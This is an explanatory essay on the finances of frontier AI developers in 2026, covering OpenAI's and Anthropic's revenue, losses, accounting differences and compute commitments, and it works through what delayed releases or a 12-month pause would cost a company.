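# Does revenue growth make AI companies less likely to slow down? The economics of frontier AI spending

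## What slowing down means and how AI companies are financed

The handful of companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability are known as frontier developers. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta, which also runs social networks; and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. For each new model, they must decide how fast to build it, when to release it and to whom, and whether its risks justify waiting.

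Few companies have ever increased their sales as fast as OpenAI and Anthropic. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined annualized revenue at $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Annualized revenue, or run rate, is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

Growth of this kind could make a company less likely to slow down because each month of waiting forgoes a larger sum. Waiting also interrupts the loop that You and Bye describe, in which better AI brings revenue, revenue pays for computing capacity, and the capacity produces better AI. But growth could also make slowing down easier. A developer that covers its costs from customers can get through a delay without asking investors for more money, and has less need to rush out a model to impress them. Growth may increase both what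 the company would lose by slowing down and its ability to bear that loss, and the balance depends a good deal on what kind of slowdown the company is considering.

### Kinds of slowdown

A slowdown is any deliberate choice by a company to go slower than it could. Delays caused by a failed training run or a shortage of chips do not count.

In a delayed release, the company finishes a model but holds it back, perhaps for further testing. It has already paid for the training, so the delay saves very little and postpones all the income from the model. With restricted access, the company sells the model only to selected customers, or with some abilities blocked, and still earns part of the income. Either choice reduces revenue immediately, and the loss is larger the more sales the company expected from the model.

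A developer that slows down by stretching out its training runs or buying fewer chips has smaller bills this year and a weaker product next year. In a pause, the company stops training more capable models for a set time but keeps selling its existing ones. You and Bye think that if model progress stopped tomorrow, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while, because many potential users have not yet adopted existing models. Their claim is about the whole industry, but a company that paused while its rivals carried on would lose customers to better models, so its sales would suffer sooner. A pause can therefore improve a company's accounts in the early months and damage them later, provided that the company can cut its spending. It may not be able to, because developers sign compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease chips and data-centre capacity (together, "compute")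 in future years. Developers often have to pay for this compute whether or not they use it.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on who else slows. In a unilateral slowdown, one company acts alone, and competitors can win the customers it disappoints. In a coordinated slowdown, several companies agree to slow together, and in a mandated one, a government requires it. If every company slows, much of the revenue is delayed rather than lost, and no company gains on another. "Pacing", a word that came into use in 2026 amid calls to slow down, means slowing the growth of capability without stopping it.

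Anthropic appears willing to take some steps alone and others only with its rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators working inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would adopt the rest of the pacing agenda only if the whole industry did. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand, so a lack of cash does not explain this condition. This is one reader's interpretation of a document written for investors, and Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

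### Where the money comes from and where it goes

AI developers earn revenue mainly from subscriptions and usage fees. They usually charge for usage by the token, a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). OpenAI has a larger consumer business than Anthropic and has added advertising and cybersecurity products, though its president, Greg Brockman, has said that more than half of its revenue comes from business customers. Usage revenue can fall quickly. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its computing bills stay fixed.

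Equity is money that investors pay for a share of the company. The company never has to repay it, but investors provide it because they expect growth. A company's first sale of shares to the public is called an initial public offering, or IPO. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reported that Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 raised $81 billion. A company receives money only for the shares it sells itself. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the IPO, lists about 801 million shares offered by the company and another 24 million offered by existing holders, who kept the proceeds from theirs.

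A company has to repay debt on a schedule, whatever it decides about its next model. Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares. A developer that belongs to a larger group can also draw on the profits of its parent's other businesses.

An AI company's money goes first to inference, which means running finished models to answer users, and this cost rises and falls with use. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, which is mostly inference. The rest goes to development spending (research, experiments and training runs for future models), staff, and data centres that the company rents or builds. A pause would most directly cut development spending. Selling less of an existing model would lower inference costs, but it would not reduce rent or debt the company has already agreed to.

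A company's operating result is its revenue minus the costs of running the business. Companies often also publish an "adjusted" version that leaves out some items, mainly the shares they give staff as pay. Neither version equals the cash a company burns. Pay in shares counts as a cost although no cash leaves the company, whereas money spent on a new data centre leaves at once but reduces the operating result over several years. Net loss can be even more misleading because it also includes financing items. Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter of 2026 came from an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes.

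### OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second quarter and nearly three times the figure a year earlier. Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. That loss excludes pay in shares, which 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) puts at $2.6 billion. Including it gives the $13.5 billion operating loss that Landymore cites.

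The growth then stopped, at least for a time. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI ended November with a run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal expectations. The poor reception of GPT-6.2, the company's newest model, was partly to blame. A 20% shortfall implies a target of about $62 billion, so OpenAI was taking in roughly $1 billion a month less than it had planned. The gap gives some idea of how much revenue is at stake for a company of this size when an expected improvement fails to arrive, although a disappointing model is not the same as a delayed one, and other causes may have contributed to the shortfall.

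Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the amended S-1 that Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. That was more than the roughly $16.3 billion it took in during the whole first half of the year. But quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to compute bought under short-term contracts, which costs far more than capacity under its multi-year deals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts spending on this short-term compute at about $5 billion. The company also booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees'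 donations. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, it made a profit.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter 2026 | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating result, third quarter | −$13.5 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin, second quarter | −150% | 19% |
| Adjusted operating margin, third quarter | −109% | 15% |
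| Funds available | about $130 billion (early December) | $146.6 billion, including a credit line (30 September, before the IPO) |
| Sources | Dina; Landymore; Forlini | Nolan |

The Anthropic column is more reliable than the OpenAI column because its figures come from a filing with the regulator. OpenAI is still a private company, and the press got its figures from investor documents and unnamed sources.

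On these numbers, the argument that revenue gives companies the means to slow down fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI. Anthropic's sales roughly cover its costs, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion. OpenAI spends more than two dollars for every dollar it takes in. Its $130 billion reserve would last a little under three years at its expected 2026 burn rate of $45 billion a year. With losses this large, that reserve cannot have come from customers. Anthropic's did not either; Mowshowitz counts $141 billion that it raised from investors, nearly all of it still unspent. Revenue growth therefore adds to the reserves mostly by persuading investors to put money in. That effect can fade, and Forlini suggests slowing growth as one reason why OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round.

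### Why the revenue figures disagree

In late September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, the figure was $50 billion. The difference came from how sales made through partners were counted, not from a loss of customers.

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider, which keeps part of the price. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 this way. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. The $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's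 sales by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis.

The counting method changes revenue and margins but not profit. Suppose the provider keeps $20 of the $100 and running the model costs $50. Under full counting, the developer has revenue of $100, costs of $70 and a profit of $30, a margin of 30%. Under partial counting, it has revenue of $80, costs of $50 and the same $30 profit, a margin of 37.5%. Whether a company could afford to slow down depends on its cash and its profit in dollars, which are the same under both methods. The method does affect comparisons of size. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue corresponds to about $68 billion a year, which is well ahead of OpenAI if OpenAI's figure is $50 billion but about level if it is $70 billion. Even this comparison is rough, because it uses a quarterly average for one company and an end-of-quarter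 rate for the other. You and Bye's $105 billion total has a similar flaw because it adds a full count to a partial one. They note that this difference inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's.

Run rates can also be misleading. OpenAI's $10 billion in the third quarter is equivalent to $40 billion a year, but its run rate at the end of that quarter was about $50 billion because sales were higher in September than in July. If sales stay at the November level through the end of December, the company will have earned roughly $35 billion in 2026. There is also no standard way to calculate a run rate. A company may extrapolate from a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. According to Landymore, OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products. A run rate calculated this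 way is partly a forecast, and it exceeds actual revenue by the most when growth is fast.

### Developers inside larger companies

Google, Meta and xAI do not depend on model sales in the same way, and it is much harder to tell from their accounts what a slowdown would cost them. Google DeepMind's reported revenue of £1.5 billion for 2023 was payment for research from other companies in the Google group. When the research organisation Epoch AI estimated developers' sales for 2023 and 2024, it had to use web traffic and app use to infer Google's income from outside customers. It left out the value of AI inside products such as Google Search, which it thought might be much larger than those sales. Meta in those years let anyone download its main Llama models and earned little from them directly, though it may have gained a great deal by building them into its own services.

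For such companies, growth in AI revenue matters less on both sides of the argument. A parent with large profits elsewhere can pay for a long delay without new investors, and a late model does not threaten its survival. A late model may still put the parent's older business at risk if a rival's AI draws people away from search or social networks, and AI revenue figures do not measure that risk.

SpaceX's AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $813 million a year earlier, and capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) of $16.44 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The company as a whole made its first operating profit since listing on the stock market. xAI's own model, Grok, accounts for only part of the AI segment's sales. *SpaceX posts first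 operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) also lists computing leases, the acquisition of the coding company Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX therefore earns money when its rivals train and run their models. If xAI alone slowed down, the lease income could continue, and SpaceX might even have more chips to rent out, but a slowdown across the industry could leave it with fewer customers for them.

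## What a frontier model costs, what it earns and how soon it is replaced

For a developer that earns its income by selling its own models, the cost of slowing down depends on how far along the next model is. The company spends most of the money for a model before the first sale, then has a limited time to earn that money back before a newer model replaces it.

### From experiments to replacement

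Work on a new model begins with researchers training many small models to test changes in design, data and training method. They discard most of these ideas and try the rest in larger trial runs, some of which fail, before starting the final training run. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge amount of text and other data by predicting what comes next. In post-training, the company turns the result into a usable product, partly by rewarding the model for completing tasks correctly. After safety tests, the company releases the model, which brings in revenue and incurs inference costs until customers move to something better or cheaper. This loss of earning power is called model obsolescence, and the newer model that causes it often comes from the same company.

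The final training run usually accounts for a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated in *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference, and that only a minority of the $5 billion went into the final training runs of models it released. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), attributed between 29% and 49% of the development cost of the models they examined to research staff pay.

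The timing of this spending discourages caution. A company that decides to slow down before the large experiments keeps most of the money. But some dangerous abilities appear only in tests of a nearly finished model, when the company has already spent almost everything and a delay saves little.

Each generation also costs more than the last. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest final training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Anthropic's total compute bill has lately risen faster, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

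### How the bill divides

The best recent figures on how a developer divides its spending come from Anthropic's S-1. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. On those numbers, four-fifths of the money went into future models. But the two amounts total $12.1 billion, well above the $8.945 billion that the filing gives for all compute and infrastructure. The $9.7 billion may include other research costs, such as staff. If the $2.4 billion was all compute, and the rest of the $8.945 billion went into development, the development share was 73%. The true share is probably between 70% and 80%, and a pause would target this development spending.

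*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger and Kidd, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that frontier developers should spend roughly equal amounts on training and inference. The reasoning is that a developer can often get the same quality of answer by training a model for longer or by letting it compute for longer on each request. It should spend more on whichever improves answers more cheaply, and under plausible assumptions it ends up spending about the same on each. Anthropic's spending may lean towards development because the estimate covers training but not the many experiments around it, and because a fast-growing company trains models this year for the much larger number of customers it expects next year.

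Serving customers has become far cheaper relative to sales. Anthropic's $2.4 billion in serving costs was 135% more than a year earlier, which implies it spent about $1 billion in the first half of 2025, when its revenue was $1.163 billion. Serving costs thus fell from about 88 cents of each dollar of revenue to 15 cents. The 15-cent figure is probably too low, because revenue includes the full value of sales through cloud providers, and the providers' cut may appear elsewhere in Anthropic's accounts. Even so, the company has much more money left from a month of sales after serving costs than it did in 2025, so it would give up more by delaying a month.

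### A profitable model inside a loss-making company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that a developer can lose more money every year even though each of its models is a good investment. In an August 2025 interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison, he gave a simplified example in which each model earns twice its training cost the year after it is trained, but the next model costs ten times as much to train.

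| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |

The model trained in 2023 cost $100 million and earned $200 million, and the model trained in 2024 also earned twice its cost. The company's losses come entirely from building the next model. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar claim that month when he told reporters that OpenAI would be very profitable without training costs.

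A company's annual profit or loss depends on what each model earns and how fast development costs grow. Suppose a model costs *C* to develop and brings in *r* × *C* the following year, after the cost of serving customers. If the company spends *g* × *C* that same year to build the next model, its result is (*r* − *g*) × *C*. In Amodei's example, *r* = 2 and *g* = 10, so the company loses eight times the cost of the model it is selling. With *r* still at 2, the loss would be 0.4 × *C* if costs grew only at the 2.4-fold rate that Cottier and colleagues measured. If *g* were 1.5, the company would make a profit every year.

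A developer can improve its finances without stopping training if its development spending grows more slowly than its sales, which is roughly what pacing would involve. But *r* is not fixed. It depends on how much better the model is than its rivals and how long it stays better, so a company that cuts *g* when its rivals don't can expect *r* to fall too.

Critics of Amodei's argument dispute how long a model earns money and which costs to count. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho of Epoch AI, 2026) estimates the finances of GPT-5 as though the model were a business of its own. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and released GPT-5.2 about four months later. The paper estimates that sales in those months left around $3 billion after the cost of inference, while OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch.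 By this estimate, GPT-5 covered its running costs but did not last long enough to recover its development costs.

The result would look better if the calculation counted only GPT-5's own training run, and worse if it included salaries, marketing and a longer period of research. No division of costs and revenue between models is entirely fair, because much of the research behind one model is also useful for the next, and customers who arrive for one model often stay for its successor. Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the industry's finances, argues that training is an ordinary running cost and should not be set aside at all, because a developer that stopped paying for it would soon have nothing competitive to sell.

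This objection matters most when a company is deciding whether to pause. Amodei's accounting shows whether past models were worth building, but Zitron's is the better guide to whether the company can stop building new ones, because it treats today's revenue as something the company has to keep renewing.

### What the accounts show

Zitron was also the first to report OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the *Financial Times* verified them in June 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with compute and owns part of the company.

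Judging by these accounts, the condition for Altman's claim to be true would be hard to satisfy. To break even in 2025 without training, OpenAI would have had to save about $21 billion, more than 60% of everything it spent. That is possible for a company with a large research programme, but it would leave only $13 billion for inference, sales, administration and all other staff.

Anthropic's figures support Amodei more clearly. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that the company had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its revenue exceeded the cost of serving customers by almost $14 billion. Sales of existing models nearly covered all its spending, including the development of new models, and the operating loss for the half-year was $693 million. Williams (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s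 financials are surprisingly strong* that the company made its first operating profit in the second quarter.

In the terms used above, *r* had overtaken *g*. Anthropic's compute spending rose almost fourfold in a year, while its revenue rose fourteenfold. It spent two dollars on compute for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025, and 55 cents a year later.

It is hard to know how far this generalises. You and Bye think the surge may have been temporary, beginning when coding agents became widely useful around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare it with the launch of ChatGPT, when OpenAI's revenue rose from about $28 million in 2022 to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, before growth slowed to a tripling in 2024. If Anthropic's growth slows in the same way while its development costs keep multiplying, it will lose money again. Its margin is still narrow enough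 that expensive short-term compute pushed it back into an operating loss in the third quarter.

### Why Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss was mostly not spending

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.748 billion, five times its revenue, but $72.388 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar securities. The net loss alone therefore doesn't show that the company was rapidly using up its cash or could not afford to wait.

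Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a convertible note and can exchange the loan for shares that are also worth $1 billion. If the share price triples, the investor's claim is worth $3 billion. A company that carries the note at its current value has to record the $2 billion increase as an expense, even though it has paid no extra cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of a more valuable company once the investor converts.

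The investor records the other side of the same change. Cape Fear Advisors point out that Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly on its Anthropic shares. OpenAI's 2025 accounts show the same effect on a smaller scale. Its net loss of $60.4 billion was about $40 billion more than its operating loss, and Cape Fear Advisors attribute the difference to securities of this kind.

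BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026) likewise separates the $72 billion charge from the cash costs of Anthropic's operations. That charge and the operating loss account for all but about $7.7 billion of the net loss, and the rest must come from other items outside the day-to-day business. The business took in more cash than it paid out. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already, so the company is unlikely to repay them in cash.

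This kind of net loss is a misleading guide to whether a company can afford a slowdown. The charge grew because investors thought Anthropic was worth more. If the company had announced a long pause while the notes were outstanding, and its valuation had fallen, it would have had to book a gain.

### How fast new models replace old ones

In the third quarter of 2026, model versions that Anthropic had released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of its revenue. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, interprets this figure from the S-1 as a sign that new models drive the company's growth. It is also strong evidence that new models quickly replace older ones. Very few businesses of this size earn so much of their revenue from products less than six months old.

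When a developer releases a new version, existing customers usually switch to it for the same work, so Anthropic would not necessarily lose 80% of its revenue if it released nothing for six months. A company that paid for Claude in March and uses a newer Claude in September counts towards the 80%, although it might have kept paying for the old version if there had been no new one.

Rapid growth also pushes up newer models' share of revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter and about $17 billion in the third. If every dollar of first-quarter revenue had stayed with the older models and only the additional $12.3 billion had gone to newer ones, the newer models would still have accounted for 72% of third-quarter revenue. Only a little over a quarter of the original revenue would have to move to raise that share to 80%. The published figure could therefore fit anything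 from most existing customers being content with the older models to nearly all of them upgrading at once.

How much revenue AI companies would lose without new models depends on how much of their growth comes from better models and how much from new users adopting existing ones. According to You and Bye, adoption will probably continue for a while after progress stops. They estimate that if OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion in annual revenue over the next year, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if capabilities stop improving in August 2027. They leave open whether each advance starts a new wave of adoption or whether demand for AI in general will become saturated. Williams suggests that demand for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, may be saturated, as one possible explanation for the slower third quarter.

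That quarter offers some evidence of what happens to a company whose models fall behind. Mowshowitz describes it as a rough patch for Anthropic, in which users disliked several of its Opus models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47%. OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing in the autumn, when its newest model disappointed. In both cases growth slowed, but revenue did not fall. However, both companies were still releasing models, and customers may be more patient when they expect an improvement within weeks than when they know that none is coming for a year.

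A company can lose revenue by replacing its own model. According to Nolan, price cuts that came with new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion over that period, so greater use far outweighed the lower prices. A developer that stopped releasing models might still have to cut the prices of its old ones to keep customers, and it would have no new model to increase use.

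Short product lives make delays expensive. Suppose a finished model would sell well for six months before a rival's next release overtook it. If the company holds it back for two months and the rival keeps to its schedule, the model loses a third of its best period. Because the previous model stays on sale, the company loses only the difference between what the new model would have earned in those two months and what the old one earns. That difference is greatest when the new model is a large improvement, and large improvements are also the most likely to need longer testing.

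### A 12-month pause, worked through

A hypothetical company has $3 billion a month left after serving its customers. This margin grows by 5% a month as long as the company spends $2.5 billion a month improving its models. These amounts are not far from Anthropic's in the first half of 2026, when it had about $2.3 billion a month left after serving customers and, on Kahn's figures, spent about $1.6 billion a month on development.

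The company now considers a 12-month pause that would cut its development spending to zero. If it pauses alone, customers leave for better models and its margin shrinks by 5% a month. If its rivals pause too, its margin stays at $3 billion.

| | No pause | Pause alone | Pause with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after serving customers, 12 months | $50.1 billion | $26.2 billion | $36.0 billion |
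| Development spending, 12 months | $30.0 billion | none | none |
| Cash gained over the year | $20.1 billion | $26.2 billion | $36.0 billion |
| Monthly margin at the end of the year | $5.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.0 billion |

Pausing saves $30 billion of development spending in either case. The company that pauses alone forgoes about $24 billion of margin, so it finishes the year $6 billion richer than if it had carried on. But its margin is down to $1.6 billion a month, compared with $5.4 billion if it had not paused. If it then resumes development at the old cost, it loses almost $1 billion a month, and within two months it has less cash than it would have had without the pause. It also has older models than its competitors and less income to spend on catching up.

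If rivals also pause, the company forgoes about $14 billion and finishes the year $16 billion better off than if it had not paused. If growth then returns to 5% a month, this advantage lasts about six months. After that, the company is poorer than it would have been, but it is following the same path a year late and has kept its place in the market.

A pause can thus raise a company's cash now but destroy much of its value later, because investors value a company mainly on its expected future earnings. A manager looking only at this year's cash would favour the pause in both cases, but a shareholder would probably oppose a unilateral pause.

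The example assumes that the company can cancel all of its development spending. If contracts for compute or other obligations meant it could cancel at most a fifth, pausing alone would leave it with less cash even in the first year. A pause with rivals would still leave it with more cash that year, as long as it could cancel about half. The assumed decline of 5% a month is the least certain number, because no leading developer has stopped improving its models for a year, so there is no record of how quickly customers would leave.

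Faster growth increases the income that a company gives up by pausing, but doesn't change the $30 billion it saves. With no growth, a company that paused alone would give up only about $10 billion. At 10% a month it would give up about $44 billion, and at just under 7% the lost income would equal the saving. Anthropic's revenue grew at nearly 14% a month in the third quarter, while OpenAI's barely grew between September and November. A company growing as fast as Anthropic would also have been raising its development budget, so a pause would save it more than the example assumes. Still, by this calculation a pause costs least for a developer whose sales have already stalled, and that developer is also the most likely to need a new model to win back customers and investors.

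## Data-centre contracts and debt that must be paid whether or not a company slows down

The 12-month pause in the last example saves money in its first year because the company can stop all its development spending at once. Real developers have much less freedom to do this because most of that spending goes on compute, which they order long before they know how much they will need, since suppliers take years to find land, power and chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Amodei said in December 2025 that a developer that orders too little loses customers to competitors, and one that orders too much may be unable to pay. Amodei said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects to do better about nine times out of ten. This margin is meant to help Anthropic survive weak demand,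 but it would also help the company through a deliberate slowdown, provided that the slowdown cost no more revenue than a bad year would.

### How developers buy compute

Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer promises to spend a minimum amount and pays the difference, called a true-up, if it uses less. A developer that has promised $10 billion and uses $6 billion of compute still pays $10 billion. The developer bears the loss if demand falls short, and the supplier can borrow against the promised income.

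Anthropic's minimum commitments to three large cloud companies total $276.2 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the shortfall, and can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it |
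| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered |

These cancellation rights all depend on a failure by the supplier, so Anthropic could not cancel because it had decided to train more slowly, whatever its reason. A short pause could still cost little if a minimum commitment applies to the whole contract rather than to each year, because Anthropic could use less compute during the pause and more afterwards.

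A developer can also lease chips and buildings for a fixed number of years. Anthropic has begun doing so through Anthropic Direct, a programme in which partners secure the sites and power and run the data centres. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, before interest. Anthropic reserves the data-centre space early and orders the chips later, when it knows its needs better. It would therefore save much more by deciding to slow down before it orders the chips than after.

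Some commitments bind Anthropic only if the supplier can raise money, find a site or get official approval. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the data-centre company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on such conditions or carry a right to terminate. But only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027, so these terms would reduce Anthropic's payments only slightly during a pause that began now.

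### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from about $265.6 billion to $900.9 billion. The lowest is from 30 June 2026, before Anthropic signed the Anthropic Direct leases and enlarged several other deals. Forlini reports a further $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years. Forlini dates their signing to 31 December 2025, but the June total is too small to include them, so Anthropic probably signed most of them after June. Adding the June total, the $417 billion and the $125.2 billion of leases gives about $808 billion, close to the "roughly $800b" that Mowshowitz took from the October S-1.

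Rijo reports that the amended S-1 of 2 November gave the first complete total for purchase commitments and leases, $895.4 billion, including those signed after 30 September. The October version had left this figure blank. Some of the increase from $800 billion may therefore come from fuller counting, although the Google commitment did grow by $6.8 billion that week. An amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion.

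EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside the $895.4 billion, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion. Most of the additional amount is for capacity on Google's own chips from 2028 to 2031, which Sean puts at $125 billion to $150 billion. Forlini's headline figure of up to $567 billion includes this Google capacity but omits the leases, so it is not an earlier version of the $895.4 billion.

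The payments stretch over almost two decades.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic could pay the first year's commitments almost three times over. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then sold 956 million shares at $83 each in its IPO, which brought in about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

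From late 2027 to 2030, the average annual payment is about 70% higher than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, so the company could not keep paying for long if its revenue only held steady. The S-1 says that Anthropic must expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments. Kahn reports that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses paying by use, and that in June customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business. That was roughly 4% of what Anthropic had promised suppliers at the same date. A year's pause would not exhaust Anthropic's cash, but it could leave the company with too little revenue when the larger bills arrive.

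OpenAI publishes no comparable schedule. Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, and neither separates firm contracts from plans, so they are a poor guide to what OpenAI would owe during a pause. Even the smaller figure is 12 times the company's run rate at the end of November 2026.

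### The SpaceX contract

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX works very differently from its contracts with the cloud companies. In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months. Either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) reproduces the passage from SpaceX's S-1. The figure in the headline of Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) is the total Anthropic would pay if neither company ended the deal early.

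The deal's maximum value then rose to $84.5 billion by late September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), and to $120.5 billion by late October. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings.

| | Terms in June 2026 | Terms in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | about $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
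| End of contract | May 2029 | during 2029 |
| First date for giving notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 (two agreements) |
| Earliest exit | early November 2026 | early April and end of May 2027 |

The revised agreement keeps the 90-day exit right, but neither company can use it as early as before. 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports the same right in the filing of 10 November.

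The clause makes the firm commitment much smaller than the headline $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to pay the full monthly price from December. If it gave notice on both agreements at the first opportunity, it would pay at most $18.6 billion between then and the end of May, about 15% of the headline amount.

SpaceX would bear the loss if it could not find another tenant. Its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. SpaceX told the regulator in June that it could easily offer the capacity to others because compute was scarce, or use it for its own models. Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short contract term.

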